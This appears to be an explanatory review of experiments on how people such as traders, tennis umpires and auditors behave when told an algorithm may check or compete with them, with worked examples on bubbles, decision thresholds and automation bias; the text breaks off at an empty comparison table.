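# How human overseers behave when they expect AI to check them or compete with them

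## The question, the settings and the measures

People who supervise, audit, judge or trade often know that a computer program may check their decisions or compete with them. Economists and psychologists have studied whether that knowledge alone changes what people do, and in which direction. The settings range from experimental markets to professional tennis. In *Bubbles in Hybrid Markets* (Farjam and Kirchkamp, 2015), students in Jena traded an artificial share after hearing that one of the other traders might be a computer program, though none was. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) studies tennis umpires, who call balls in or out knowing that a player can appeal to Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed. If the reconstruction contradicts the call, a large screen shows the mistake to the whole stadium.

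In a market, a machine competes with the trader and may take profits the trader hoped for, but it does not check anyone's decisions. Hawk-Eye checks the umpire's decisions, which makes it a simple case of AI oversight, an arrangement in which an AI system checks someone's decisions and can expose or overrule them. In human oversight of AI, a person checks a machine, as when a radiologist reviews a program's reading of a scan. A hospital could combine the two arrangements by adding a program that audits both the radiologist and the scan reader, so that the radiologist checks one program and is checked by another.

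The consequences of a mistake differ between settings. A trader who misjudges the market in an anonymous laboratory loses only money. An umpire whom a machine shows to be wrong faces embarrassment, a dispute and possibly damage to their career. The radiologist may have to answer for the program's errors as well as her own. Applying results about traders to overseers, the people whose job is to check, approve or correct decisions made by people or machines, therefore requires further argument. Many of the trading programs also follow only a few fixed rules, so "AI" is a generous term for them.

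### Expecting a machine and meeting one

A trading program can affect a market in two ways. Its orders move prices, whether or not anyone knows about it, and people who know about it may trade differently. An announcement effect is a change in behaviour caused by hearing that an algorithm is or may be present, apart from anything the algorithm does. In *Algorithmic trading in experimental markets with human traders*, a survey of laboratory studies, Bao, Nekrasova and colleagues treat this effect as a separate question and judge the evidence on it mixed.

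A little notation shows why it is hard to measure. Let Y(a, m) be the average outcome, for instance the gap between market prices and the share's true worth. Here a is 1 if people have heard an announcement and 0 if not, and m is 1 if a machine is really at work and 0 if not. The difference between a market with an announced machine and an ordinary market then splits into two parts:

Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)] + [Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)]

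The left-hand bracket is the announcement effect, and the right-hand bracket is the effect the machine adds once people already expect it. A study that observes only Y(1,1) and Y(0,0) gives only the sum of the two, which can be large even if the announcement effect is zero or has the opposite sign.

Akiyama, Hanaki and Ishikawa ran an experiment in which one person traded in a market with five programs. They told the person that the other traders were programs and would trade only at the share's true worth. No bubble appeared, but Farjam and Kirchkamp point out that the programs' own trades could explain this. So could the person's knowledge that the other traders were programs, or that all of them would trade only at the true worth.

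To isolate the effect of the announcement, a researcher has to hold m fixed and vary only a. Farjam and Kirchkamp held m at 0. They compared two groups in which nobody traded with a program, and told one group that a program might be present. The announcement was honest, because other participants who heard it did trade with one. Grossklags and Schmidt, whose work Bao and colleagues review, also compared markets with m held at 1. A program traded in every market, but the experimenters disclosed it in only some. The two comparisons may give different results, because people who are told about a program and then trade alongside it can learn what it is like.

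The wording of the instructions also matters. Grossklags and Schmidt explained algorithmic traders only to the participants they told about one, so those participants learned about algorithms in general at the same time as they learned about their particular market. Farjam and Kirchkamp gave everyone the same description and varied only whether a program could be present.

Nobody can run such a design on working umpires, but tennis comes fairly close. Umpires make their first call without seeing Hawk-Eye's assessment, and players in the early years of the system challenged only around 2.6 percent of points. Umpires therefore faced possible review on nearly every close call, though few of those calls were actually reviewed. The effects of expecting review and of experiencing it are still hard to separate fully, because an umpire whom Hawk-Eye contradicted half an hour earlier may be influenced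 by either on the next call.

### A market with a known right price

Much of the trading evidence comes from one kind of experimental asset market, in which laboratory participants trade an artificial share whose true worth anyone can calculate. Smith, Suchanek and Williams (1988) introduced this design in *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets*. *A Review of Research into Smith, Suchanek and Williams Markets*, which covers 33 published articles and 25 working papers, describes it as the most commonly used design for experimental asset markets.

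Participants start with some cash and some shares and trade through a continuous double auction, in which anyone can post an offer to buy or sell at any time and a trade happens when someone accepts it. Trading usually lasts 15 rounds. At the end of each round, every share pays its owner a dividend of 0, 8, 28 or 60 units of laboratory money, each with equal probability. Shares are worthless after the final dividend.

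The average dividend is (0 + 8 + 28 + 60) / 4 = 24. The fundamental value of a share, the expected sum of the payments it has still to make, is therefore 24 times the number of rounds left:

- at the start, 15 × 24 = 360;
- after seven rounds, 8 × 24 = 192;
- before the last dividend, 24.

Farjam and Kirchkamp gave participants a printed table of the share values and asked control questions to check that they understood the market. Each of the six traders in a market began with four shares and 720 units of cash, enough to buy two more shares at the opening value.

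If all traders were rational and indifferent to risk, and all knew this about one another, they would have no reason to trade at any price other than fundamental value. With real participants, however, prices usually open below fundamental value, climb quickly past it, and drop back towards it near the end. The stretch well above fundamental value is the bubble, and the fall is the crash. Smith and colleagues observed bubbles in 14 of their 22 experiments, and the tendency weakened as traders gained experience.

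Prices often rise above the most that the remaining dividends could pay. After seven rounds that maximum is 8 × 60 = 480, so anyone who buys a share at 500 and holds it to the end is certain to lose money. The purchase makes sense only if somebody else will pay more later. Confusion no doubt explains some of these trades, but beliefs about the other traders can clearly matter too, so the market is a natural place to test what happens when people think one of those traders is a machine.

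The design also lets researchers measure mispricing exactly, as price minus fundamental value. A trade at 300 after seven rounds is 108 too high. Few real decisions can be scored this way. Almog and colleagues give the example of judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. If a judge detains someone, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court, so nobody can count the mistaken detentions. Researchers can count mistaken calls in tennis because Hawk-Eye records where balls land whether or not a player challenges, with a reported average error of 3.6 millimetres.

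### Two kinds of error and a threshold

Many overseers answer yes-or-no questions. An auditor, for example, must decide whether a payment is fraudulent. She can err by flagging an honest payment (a false yes) or passing a fraudulent one (a false no). One mistake is usually worse for her than the other, and standard decision theory gives the best policy in that case.

Suppose she puts the probability of fraud at p. If she says yes, she is wrong with probability 1 − p, so her expected cost is (1 − p) × (cost of a false yes). If she says no, her expected cost is p × (cost of a false no). Saying yes is cheaper whenever

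p > (cost of a false yes) / (cost of a false yes + cost of a false no).

If a false yes carries a loss of 1 and a false no a loss of 4, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, so she flags any payment she thinks is more than 20 percent likely to be fraudulent. Suppose her employer then installs a program that re-examines the payments she passed and reports any missed fraud to her manager, and this raises the loss from a false no to 9. The threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1.

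She now makes quite different mistakes, although her eyesight, training and effort have not changed. Suppose 100 payments each have a 15 percent chance of being fraudulent. Under the old threshold she passes them all and misses 15 frauds on average. Under the new one she flags them all and wrongly accuses 85 honest payers on average. Her errors rise from 15 to 85, but by her own reckoning she has done the right thing, because the 15 missed frauds would now cost her 135 and the false alarms cost her 85. Her employer or the 85 payers may disagree, since the rule uses the costs that the overseer bears, which can differ from the costs to everyone else.

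Under the rules of tennis, the two kinds of mistaken line call have different consequences. If Hawk-Eye overturns an "in" call during a rally, the point ends. If it overturns an "out" call, play has already stopped, so the chair umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and players can dispute that decision. Officials who want to avoid such disputes would call more doubtful balls in, and Almog and colleagues find a shift in that direction.

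The rule is useful even if line umpires don't calculate a ratio during play. It separates changes in attention from changes in the threshold, which a single accuracy figure combines. Closer attention gives a person better information, which can lower both error rates, while moving the threshold lowers one and raises the other. Researchers who report only the total number of errors can miss a large change in behaviour, or mistake a moved threshold for carelessness.

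### Automation bias, accountability and overconfidence

A person who sees the machine's output before deciding can make another sort of error. In *Automation bias*, a study of airline-style cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues use the title term for mistakes that pilots make when they treat automated cues as a substitute for looking and thinking. A person may miss a problem because the machine did not flag it (an omission error) or follow the machine's wrong advice (a commission error).

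In the experiment reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct software support cut participants' prescribing errors by 58.8 percent, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6 percent. When the software failed to give a needed alert, participants missed 28.7 percent more prescribing errors than in a control condition without the software. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act now mentions automation bias by name and requires providers to deliver high-risk systems in a way that lets human overseers stay aware of their possible tendency to over-rely on the output.

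Deference is broader than automation bias. It means adopting the machine's judgement in place of one's own, whether or not the machine is right. Someone who defers to an accurate machine will score well, and their deference shows up as automation bias only when the machine is wrong.

People are accountable when they expect to have to justify their decisions to someone who can reward or punish them. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) break accountability down into who must answer to whom, for what, under which ground rules and with what consequences. Psychologists sometimes use a narrower definition. In *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement*, Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues asked people to grade their own essays and defined accountability as the expectation of explaining, justifying and defending those grades.

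Accountability has mixed effects in the research that Tetlock and Mellers review. In some studies accountable people gave better-calibrated probabilities and paid more attention to evidence against their view. In others they grew defensive, kept putting money into failing projects, or avoided risk more or less indiscriminately. Much may depend on what the person has to answer for. Under process accountability a superior asks how someone reached a decision, while under outcome accountability the superior asks only whether it was right. Hawk-Eye checks only the outcome, since the screen shows where the ball landed but not how carefully the umpire watched it.

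*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three mistakes. Overestimation is thinking one did better than one did, like a student who believes he got five quiz questions right when he got three. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high against others, like a student who thinks she came top when half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too sure of what one knows. When researchers ask people for ranges that should contain the right answer 90 percent of the time, fewer than half of the ranges do.

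These mistakes tend not to occur together. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their scores but believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they tend to underestimate their scores but believe they did better than others. Moore and Healy argue that people have imperfect information about their own performance and worse information about everyone else's, so their guesses stay close to what they expected beforehand, especially for other people. Suppose a student expects scores of 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but she and everyone else score 9. She might guess 8 for herself and 6 for the others, underestimating her score while overplacing herself.

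When a machine corrects an overseer, she sees some of her own errors, so correction bears most directly on overestimation. She cannot tell from it how she ranks unless she also learns how her colleagues did. Studies also use "overconfidence" to mean different things. Farjam and Kirchkamp, for instance, asked participants how well they expected to trade compared with the others, which measures placement but not the other two kinds of overconfidence.

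### Four views of what the knowledge does

Researchers' findings and arguments support four competing views, each predicting a different pattern in the decisions people make before the machine acts. The first is that people become more careful, so prices move closer to fundamental value and both kinds of mistake become rarer. The second, more sceptical view is that people hardly change, and any differences come from the machine's own actions or from how the experimenters described it. The third is that people make less effort and defer to the machine because they count on it to catch what they miss. The fourth is that people change which mistakes they make, making fewer of the errors that would harm them most if the machine exposed them and accepting more of the other kind.

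## The case that expecting an algorithm makes people more careful

Telling people that an algorithm may be present could improve their decisions in two ways. Traders who expect a rational opponent may stop paying inflated prices in the hope that somebody else will pay even more. Employees who expect a check may stop cutting corners. The algorithm doesn't have to do anything in either case, or even exist, so if this view is right, an announcement is a very easy way to change behaviour. Farjam and Kirchkamp conclude that policymakers who want smaller bubbles in financial markets should emphasise to human traders that they share the market with algorithms.

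### Betting on other people's mistakes

Suppose seven rounds of the standard experimental market have passed, so a share's fundamental value is 192. A trader can buy a share at 250 and hopes to resell it at once for 308. If nobody wants it, she will keep it and collect dividends worth 192 on average. She gains 58 if she resells the share and loses 58 on average if she keeps it. If she is indifferent to risk, she buys only when she thinks the chance of a resale is above one half.

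With five other people in the market, she puts the chance of a resale at 55 percent and buys. Suppose she then hears that one of the five may be a program, and she assumes that a program would never pay more than fundamental value. If the program is there, she has four possible buyers instead of five, and the chance of a resale drops to perhaps 44 percent. If she thinks there is an even chance that the program is there, her overall estimate is 49.5 percent, and she no longer buys. The other traders can reason the same way, and each one who decides not to buy leaves the rest with one fewer possible buyer. An announcement about a single program could therefore move prices quite a lot.

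The announcement would not change every trader's decision. A trader who initially put the chance of resale at 80 percent would still buy after hearing it, and one who wrongly believes the share is worth 250 isn't thinking about resale.

### The experiment in Jena

Farjam and Kirchkamp ran their main experiment between July and November 2014 with 216 participants, most of them students. They recruited only men to reduce variation within groups, because earlier studies had found that men and women trade and take risks differently. Each of the three groups had 72 participants, divided into 12 markets of six traders.

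| Group | Who traded | What participants heard |
|---|---|---|
| A | people only | no program is present |
| B | people only | a program may be present |
| C | people and one program | a program may be present |

Comparing group A with group B shows the effect of the announcement, and including group C made the announcement to B truthful. Participants in B and C were told they were in one of those two groups and could not find out which, so those in B had a real chance of meeting a program.

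The program in group C offered its shares at exactly fundamental value and bid less than that for other people's shares. Participants knew that a passive human participant would receive whatever the program earned. Otherwise people in group B might have traded differently simply because they did not mind taking money from a machine.

People's ideas of a trading program range from a flawless calculator to something much cruder. To bring these ideas closer together, Farjam and Kirchkamp first held two pilot sessions with 12 people in total. After trading in the same kind of market, the pilot participants wrote down how they expected a program to trade, how it would differ from a person, and how it would change the market and their own trading. The researchers turned the answers into a word cloud, with more frequent words shown larger. Words describing what programs do appeared in green, and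 words the pilot participants had negated appeared in red. All participants in the main experiment saw the cloud before learning which group they were in, and were told that the program followed it.

This kept the researchers from imposing their own idea of a trading program, although they concede that how they processed the answers may still have hinted at what they hoped to find. It also means the result depends on what students in Jena imagined in 2014. People who think of trading programs as predators, or as badly written software, might react differently.

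Group A also differed slightly from an ordinary market, because its members had just seen a description of trading programs before learning that none would take part. The experiment therefore compares people who can rule out a program with people who cannot. It has no group of people who never thought about trading programs at all.

Participants traded through the 15 one-minute rounds twice. The researchers then asked group B whether a program had been active, and 13 of the 72 thought so. Farjam and Kirchkamp reason that if this much uncertainty remained after two full markets, there must have been considerable uncertainty at the start, so the announcement had worked. A yes-or-no question measures this only roughly, because someone who thought a program 40 percent likely would answer "no", just like someone who was sure there was none. But the answers suggest that many people in group B ended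 up with a fairly weak suspicion, or none.

### How large and how certain the effect is

Prices stayed closer to fundamental value in group B. To estimate by how much, Farjam and Kirchkamp fitted a model that, slightly simplified, looks like this:

price − fundamental value = constant + (1 + group coefficient + trader traits) × λ(t) + random differences

Here λ(t) is a smoothed curve of average mispricing at each moment t, regardless of what participants had heard. The trader traits are the buyer's and seller's attitudes to risk and loss and their overconfidence. The group coefficient scales the curve. It is estimated at 0.048 for group A and −0.248 for group B, so, leaving the traits aside, the model multiplies average mispricing by 1.048 in group A and by 0.752 in group B. When the average price is 50 units too high, the model puts this part of the mispricing at about 52 units in group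 A and 38 in group B. It is therefore about 28 percent smaller in group B, where a program was possible, than in group A.

The coefficient scales the whole curve, including any early period when prices are below fundamental value. It therefore measures the size of the entire swing around that value, not just the bubble.

The posterior odds that group A's coefficient is the larger are 20,000 to 1. Posterior odds are the probability of one conclusion divided by the probability of its opposite, given the data and the model. Farjam and Kirchkamp drew 40,000 sets of plausible coefficients from their model, so these odds mean that group A's coefficient was the smaller in about two sets. The odds concern only the direction of the effect. The 95 percent credible interval for the difference between the two coefficients, 0.15 to 0.44, is a better guide to its size.

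Odds of 20,000 to 1 are very high for an experiment with 12 markets on each side, and they probably overstate the certainty. The model allows each market its own price level, but not its own bubble size beyond what the announcement and the traders' traits explain. If some groups of six happen to produce large bubbles and others small ones, chance could have placed more of the groups with small bubbles in B, and the model would treat the many trades in those markets as evidence of the announcement's effect. The markets did differ widely in price level, with an estimated standard deviation of 42 units, almost three times the 15-unit gap in the example above.

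Evidence on the other two outcomes is much weaker. The price change from one trade to the next was about 5 units smaller in group B (interval from 14 units smaller to 4 units larger), with odds of about 6.6 to 1 that the change was smaller. The time between trades was about 4 seconds shorter (interval from 16 seconds shorter to 7 seconds longer), with odds of about 3.4 to 1 that trading was faster.

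Farjam and Kirchkamp describe trading speed inconsistently. In their November 2015 working paper, they write in one sentence that people traded faster when no program was possible, but their estimate and concluding discussion indicate the opposite. In the February 2015 version, they concluded from nearly identical estimates that the announcement had no clear effect on speed or volatility. In the abstract of the 2018 published version, they mention only the smaller bubbles. The February conclusion is safer because the intervals are so wide.

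The stakes were also small. Participants earned about 11 euros on average, and only one task or market, drawn at random at the end, counted towards their pay. Young men who risk only a few euros in an anonymous market may speculate more freely than people with careers or savings at risk, so there may have been more speculation for the announcement to remove than there would be elsewhere.

### What traders believe about one another

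Farjam and Kirchkamp say they can only speculate about why the announcement worked. One possible explanation they give is that people expect a program to trade more rationally than a person would. In *To see is to believe*, Cheung, Hedegaard and Palan (2014) tested part of this idea without machines, by changing what traders knew about one another's understanding of the market.

Their markets in Copenhagen had ten traders each and used the same dividends as the Jena experiment. For the training, Cheung and colleagues asked participants 30 questions about what a share would still pay, working backwards from the last round, first as a buyer and then as a seller. Nobody could start trading until everyone who had to answer the questions had got them all right. The experiment had four versions, with six markets in each:

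- everyone had the training, and everyone knew this;
- everyone had the training, but nobody knew whether the others in their market had;
- nobody had the training, but everyone waited while other people in the room completed it, in case extra time to think made a difference;
- nobody had the training and nobody waited.

To keep trained people from knowing about one another, the experimenters told them that exactly ten of the twenty people in the room would answer the questions, but not that those ten would trade together.

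When everyone knew that everyone had been trained, mispricing was significantly smaller than in untrained markets. When people had the same training but did not know about the others', mispricing was in between. In an earlier draft from 2012, however, Cheung and colleagues wrote that training without shared knowledge left mispricing as great as no training. It is therefore uncertain how much private training helps, but in both the drafts and the published version, knowing about the others' training reduced mispricing beyond any effect of the training itself.

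People with the same understanding of the share traded closer to its value when they knew that the others understood it too, which supports the reasoning about resale in the earlier example. However, participants in Copenhagen learned something definite about all nine other traders, while those in Jena heard only that one of the other five might be a program. The Copenhagen experiment also cannot show that people regard a program as a competent trader.

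Akiyama, Hanaki and Ishikawa (2017), in *It is Not Just Confusion! Strategic Uncertainty in An Experimental Asset Market*, compared markets in which one person knowingly traded with five programs to markets of six people. Each share paid a fixed 12 units in each of ten rounds, so its fundamental value started at 120 and fell by 12 a round. The programs' orders would hold prices near fundamental value, so the researchers looked at what people expected before any trading. All 173 participants, at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, forecast the price in every round.

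Akiyama and colleagues measured how far each person's forecasts were from fundamental value, on average, as a share of the average fundamental value of 66. The median was 0.583 (about 38 units) among people facing other people and 0.315 (about 21 units) among people facing programs. Someone who knows that five programs will trade at fundamental value has no good reason to forecast anything else, so the researchers attribute those 21 units to confusion. They attribute the rest of the 38 units, about 46 percent, to uncertainty about what other people will do.

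The difference between facing people and facing programs depended heavily on how well participants reasoned. They took a short test whose questions have tempting wrong answers. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Among those with full marks, the median gap was 0.570 when they faced people and 0.183 when they faced programs. Akiyama and colleagues found no significant difference among those with low marks. Good reasoners apparently knew what the share was worth but expected other people to misprice it, while weaker reasoners misjudged prices whoever they faced.

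If the same is true in Jena, the announcement should have worked mainly on people who already understood the market and done little for those who were confused. Farjam and Kirchkamp did not give participants this test, so their results cannot confirm it, but their printed value tables and control questions should have ensured that many participants understood the market.

The Japanese result is weaker evidence about vague announcements. A participant who knows that five of the six traders will trade at fundamental value can forecast prices by copying the table of values. Someone who hears only that one of six traders may be a program, without knowing how it would trade, learns much less.

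Betting on other people's mistakes explains only part of the mispricing, so an announcement that discourages such bets leaves the rest in place. Cheung and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lei, Noussair and Plott banned resale, so that nobody could buy a share in order to sell it on. Many participants still traded at prices that were certain to lose them money. The 28 percent reduction in mispricing in Jena is at least compatible with a partial effect, though the experiments measured mispricing in different ways.

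It is also a stretch to say that this mechanism makes anyone more careful. The trader who stops buying at 250 is making the same calculation as before with a lower chance of finding a buyer, not examining the share more closely. A radiologist cannot resell a diagnosis, so nothing in her work corresponds directly to this calculation. Evidence that traders stop speculating is therefore weak evidence that overseers would pay closer attention.

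### Calmer traders

Farjam and Kirchkamp's other candidate explanation is that people are less excited when they may be dealing with a computer. They draw on two sets of studies. In research on computer games by Mandryk and colleagues and by Weibel and colleagues, players were more aroused when they knew they were playing with or against people rather than a program. In experimental markets, Andrade, Odean and Lin used short videos to stir participants' emotions before trading, and Breaban and Noussair read emotions from participants' faces. Both teams found larger bubbles when traders were excited.

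Together, these findings would explain a smaller bubble in group B, but nobody measured excitement in Jena. The game players also knew for certain what kind of opponent they had. Everyone in group B knew that most of the other traders were people, and most ended up thinking that all the others were. It isn't obvious that suspecting one trader of being an algorithm would calm anybody.

Researchers could test the two explanations by telling participants to expect a program that trades foolishly. If computers calm people regardless of how they trade, bubbles should still shrink. If people respond to a program's rationality, bubbles should stay the same or grow, because a foolish program is one more buyer for overpriced shares. The Jena experiment described only one sort of program, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

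Other research on how people treat computers gives this view less support. Farjam and Kirchkamp report brain-imaging studies in which areas associated with social interaction were less active when people played against computers, and say that people in these experiments put more effort into games against human opponents. People who put in less effort against a computer seem unlikely to be more careful. Farjam and Kirchkamp also cite Nass and Moon, who found that people are polite to computers and return their favours while saying that doing so makes no sense. If people treat computers much like other people, telling them to expect an algorithm should change their behaviour little.

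### A program that profits from mistakes

In a 2006 experiment, Grossklags and Schmidt announced a program that was actually trading. The experiment used a prediction market, where shares pay out according to how an uncertain event turns out. As Bao and colleagues describe it, participants could trade five related shares, and an arbitrage program looked for inconsistent prices. A complete set of the shares pays a known total. If that total is 100 and the five shares together cost 95, the program buys one of each for a certain profit of 5. The program took part in roughly one in five trades.

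The experiment had three versions: no program, a program that participants did not know about, and a program that the experimenters announced. On average, prices were further from fundamental value with the unannounced program than with no program. Prices were closer to fundamental value when the experimenters announced the program than when the same program ran in secret.

Grossklags and Schmidt attribute the harm to the program taking profitable trades before people could. People then traded less, and prices reflected less of what they knew. Once participants knew about the program, they traded more conservatively and bid closer to fundamental value. Farjam and Kirchkamp report that they also traded slightly less, though that difference was not statistically significant.

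This is closer to care in the ordinary sense than anything in the Jena experiment. An arbitrage program makes money from badly priced orders, so a trader who knows about it has a reason to check her orders before posting them. The improvement may be partly due to the general explanation of algorithms that only the informed participants received. Leal and Hanaki, and later Angerer and colleagues, told participants that programs might be trading in their markets and found no improvement in prices.

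### Expecting to be caught

An overseer is more like someone whose mistakes a program can exploit than someone who hopes to resell an overpriced share. In a simple economic model of the fear of detection, a person cuts a corner if the benefit is greater than the probability of being caught multiplied by the penalty. Suppose an auditor can save effort worth 10 to her by approving a file unread, but would suffer a loss of 200 if her manager found out. If she thinks the chance of discovery is 4 percent, her expected loss is 8 and she skips the file. If she hears that a program will re-examine some of the files and raises her estimate to 10 percent, her expected loss is 20 and she reads it. Because her decision depends on her estimate, announcing the program can change what she does before it has examined any files.

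*Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) tested this model on call-centre employees who asked people for donations. Their pay gave them a reason to report donations that nobody had promised, and the employer called some of the supposed donors back to check. The researchers experimentally varied the monitoring, and a significant share of employees cheated more when the risk of being caught seemed lower. A substantial share did not respond at all, and the difference was related to how well employees felt their employer treated them. Announcing a checker can improve little in a workforce that already behaves honestly.

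Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. For some villages, the chance of a government audit rose from 4 percent to 100 percent, and officials there knew in advance that the auditors would come. Olken measured missing expenditure as the gap between what each village claimed to have spent and what independent engineers estimated the road should have cost. The certainty of an audit cut missing expenditure by eight percentage points. Because the auditors did visit, some of that reduction may have come from the audits themselves rather than from expecting them.

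Olken also found that villages facing an audit had less money go missing but gave more of the project's jobs to relatives of the officials in charge, a practice that auditors had more trouble detecting.

People did the checking in both studies, so the results apply to AI oversight only if people take a program's scrutiny as seriously as a person's. Both studies also concern deliberate misconduct, which people can stop by choice. An overseer who misreads a scan while doing her best is not weighing a benefit against a penalty, and a greater chance of detection helps only if she can be more attentive. Tennis umpires apparently could, since Almog and colleagues find that they made fewer mistakes overall once Hawk-Eye could correct them.

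## The case that announcing an algorithm changes little

If people trade more sensibly when they expect an algorithm, the effect should also appear outside Jena. Two other teams told traders that a program might be present when none was, and neither found a reliable improvement in prices. A third team let participants run trading robots themselves and found that bubbles were just as large. These results support the view that an announcement does little by itself, although none of them rules out a modest effect.

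### An announcement without a description

*Arbitrage bots in experimental asset markets* (Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat, 2023) mainly studied how real trading programs affect prices, and tested the announcement as a secondary question. Students in Newcastle traded two related shares for ten rounds. Share A paid a random dividend each round, and share B paid the same amount plus 24. With five rounds left, B was therefore worth 5 × 24 = 120 more than A, whatever the dividends turned out to be. If B cost only 90 more than A at that point, a trader could buy B, sell A and make a certain profit of 30. The programs searched for such gaps.

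No algorithm traded in 16 of the 40 sessions. In eight of those, the instructions did not mention algorithms. In the other eight, participants read that a trading algorithm might take part and could buy and sell like anyone else. They would not learn its strategy or whether it was active. The instructions were otherwise the same.

Angerer and colleagues found no significant effect of the announcement on mispricing, which they measured as the average distance between price and fundamental value, divided by the average fundamental value. Mispricing was 0.319 with the announcement and 0.428 without it (p = 0.208). If the announcement had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least this large about one time in five. The prices of the two shares were also less out of line with each other when there was an announcement (0.273 against 0.369), but that difference was not significant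 either (p = 0.600).

Mispricing was about 25 percent lower with the announcement, close to the 28 percent estimated in Jena, so this result is not evidence of no effect. The similarity may be a coincidence because the two experiments measured mispricing differently, but a result this close to the original is hardly strong evidence against it.

The test was also demanding, with eight sessions on each side. It compares every announced session with every unannounced one, which makes 64 pairs. The announced session has to show less mispricing in at least 51 of them to reach the usual 5 percent threshold. A p-value of 0.208 corresponds to about 44 pairs.

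The participants who did trade with a program had read the same announcement, so the averages fit the formula from the first section. Let Y be how far the two share prices were out of line with each other. For the program that posted its own offers to buy and sell, the formula gives:

0.095 − 0.369 = (0.273 − 0.369) + (0.095 − 0.273)

Of the total improvement of 0.274, 0.096 (about a third) comes from the announcement and 0.178 from the program's trading. Angerer and colleagues instead treated the announcement as having no effect and pooled all 16 sessions without a program. The data are compatible with either reading.

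Newcastle was also a poor place to test whether an announcement discourages people from buying overpriced shares to resell. Participants could borrow cash and sell shares they did not own, and prices were on average below fundamental value, so there was probably less such speculation to discourage. If the announcement made people generally more reluctant to buy, it might have pushed prices further below fundamental value.

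### Expecting a manipulator or a market maker

Jacob Leal and Hanaki (2018), in *Algorithmic Trading, What if It is Just an Illusion?*, did tell participants how the program would trade, but the programs they described were quite unlike the one in Jena. According to Bao and colleagues, the experiment had three versions that differed only in their instructions. One did not mention programs. Another said that participants might meet a spoofer, a program that posts a large order it is designed to cancel once other traders have reacted, and trades in the opposite direction. The third described a market maker, which keeps offers to buy and sell open so that others can trade easily.

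In the 2018 working paper, people who expected either program made initial price forecasts further from fundamental value. Their forecasts were also more volatile, and they waited longer before posting their first orders. Bao and colleagues add that the initial forecasts were higher on average.

The effect on prices is less clear. Bao and colleagues write that the announcement did not affect prices, but also that prices were further from fundamental value in both versions with an announcement. They may mean that the difference was not statistically significant. Angerer and colleagues, who also found no effect, cite the working paper as agreeing with them.

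The published article, *Algorithmic trading, what if it is just an illusion?* (2024), fits that description less well. Its abstract reports that expecting spoofers can at first hinder prices from moving towards fundamental value. As in 2018, first forecasts are further off, but now especially among people who expect market makers. Those people also traded differently over time, and past prices influenced their offers differently. The delay in first orders, one of the three main results in 2018, no longer appears in the abstract. Counting this experiment as a null result based on the earlier citations overlooks some harm reported in the later version.

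The resale calculation suggests why the description of the algorithm might matter. A market maker always offers to buy, unlike a program that refuses to overpay, so a trader who expects a market maker may think reselling will be easier and forecast a higher price. A trader who expects a spoofer has reason to distrust the orders on the screen and wait before trading. Both explanations are guesses, but they show that telling traders an algorithm may be present need not reassure them.

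The experiment also shows that traders can change when they enter the market and what they expect from it without any clear change in how far prices are from fundamental value. A study that measured only prices could miss these changes.

A general warning also doesn't necessarily protect people from a program that is manipulating the market. Bao and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment by Veiga and Vorsatz with twelve traders, a third of whom knew what the share would pay. A program bought ten of the 24 shares to push the price up and then sold them. Participants knew that a program was present but not what it was doing, and it still distorted prices when the share was worth little. The comparison market had no program, so we can't tell whether the warning reduced the distortion, but it did not prevent it.

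Even a full explanation of an algorithm may change little. In a 2005 experiment by Rietz, also in the survey, participants read how an arbitrage program worked before they traded green and blue shares alongside it. One share of each color together always paid 50 cents, and the program kept the two prices consistent with that total. But the blue share, worth 15 cents, sold for too much, and the green share, worth 35 cents, sold for too little.

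### Markets in which participants ran the robots

*Humans in charge of trading robots* (Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues, 2024) reported 17 sessions of the standard 15-round market, nearly all with eight participants. People traded only by hand in four sessions, and could also launch simple robots in the other 13. A "maker" robot keeps an offer open at a price its owner has chosen, while a "taker" robot waits for somebody else to post an offer that meets its owner's price. Trading was anonymous, so nobody could tell whether they were trading with a person or a robot, but everyone in these 13 sessions knew that it could be a robot.

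The researchers predicted that this knowledge would reduce mispricing even if nobody launched a robot. They found bubbles that were just as large and just as frequent. In the manual sessions, prices were on average 179 cents away from fundamental value, which itself averaged 400 cents over the 15 rounds. The robot sessions came in three versions:

- 172 cents when participants could stop their robots at any time;
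- 209 cents when they could not stop a robot during a round;
- 161 cents when they also paid a penalty for not launching one in time.

None of these figures differed significantly from the manual sessions. The average of price minus fundamental value was lower in all three robot versions, but this does not necessarily mean the bubbles were smaller. Early prices in the robot sessions were further below fundamental value, which offset some of the later overpricing in the average.

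Sudden price jumps and crashes were more common in the early rounds of the robot sessions. In the first of these sessions, participants launched 35 robots in the opening round, although no more than about five ran at once. Prices swung as participants stopped robots and launched others. However, Asparouhova and colleagues found significantly more jumps and crashes than in manual trading only when participants had to use robots or pay a penalty, not when robots were simply available.

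This is weaker evidence about the effect of expecting robots than the Newcastle experiment, despite the larger bubbles. Robots took part in between two thirds and four fifths of trades, so comparing the robot and manual sessions can't separate the effect of expecting robots from the effect of trading with them.

The robots also followed prices chosen by other participants, so someone who expects another participant to overpay has no reason to expect better from that participant's robot. Participants in the robot sessions spent longer in training than those in the manual sessions. Nine of the robot sessions took place in 2022 and 2023, whereas all four manual sessions took place in September 2017.

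The combined effect may still be the more useful figure for a financial regulator, because markets where traders expect algorithms usually contain some. Bao and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms already accounted for more than 70 percent of US stock trading volume in 2011. A trader who knows this learns little from another announcement, so even if announcing algorithms shrinks bubbles in the laboratory, it might not do so on a stock exchange.

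### Comparing the experiments

The table sets these experiments beside the two that gave more encouraging results.

| Experiment | What people heard | Market | Sessions or versions compared | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
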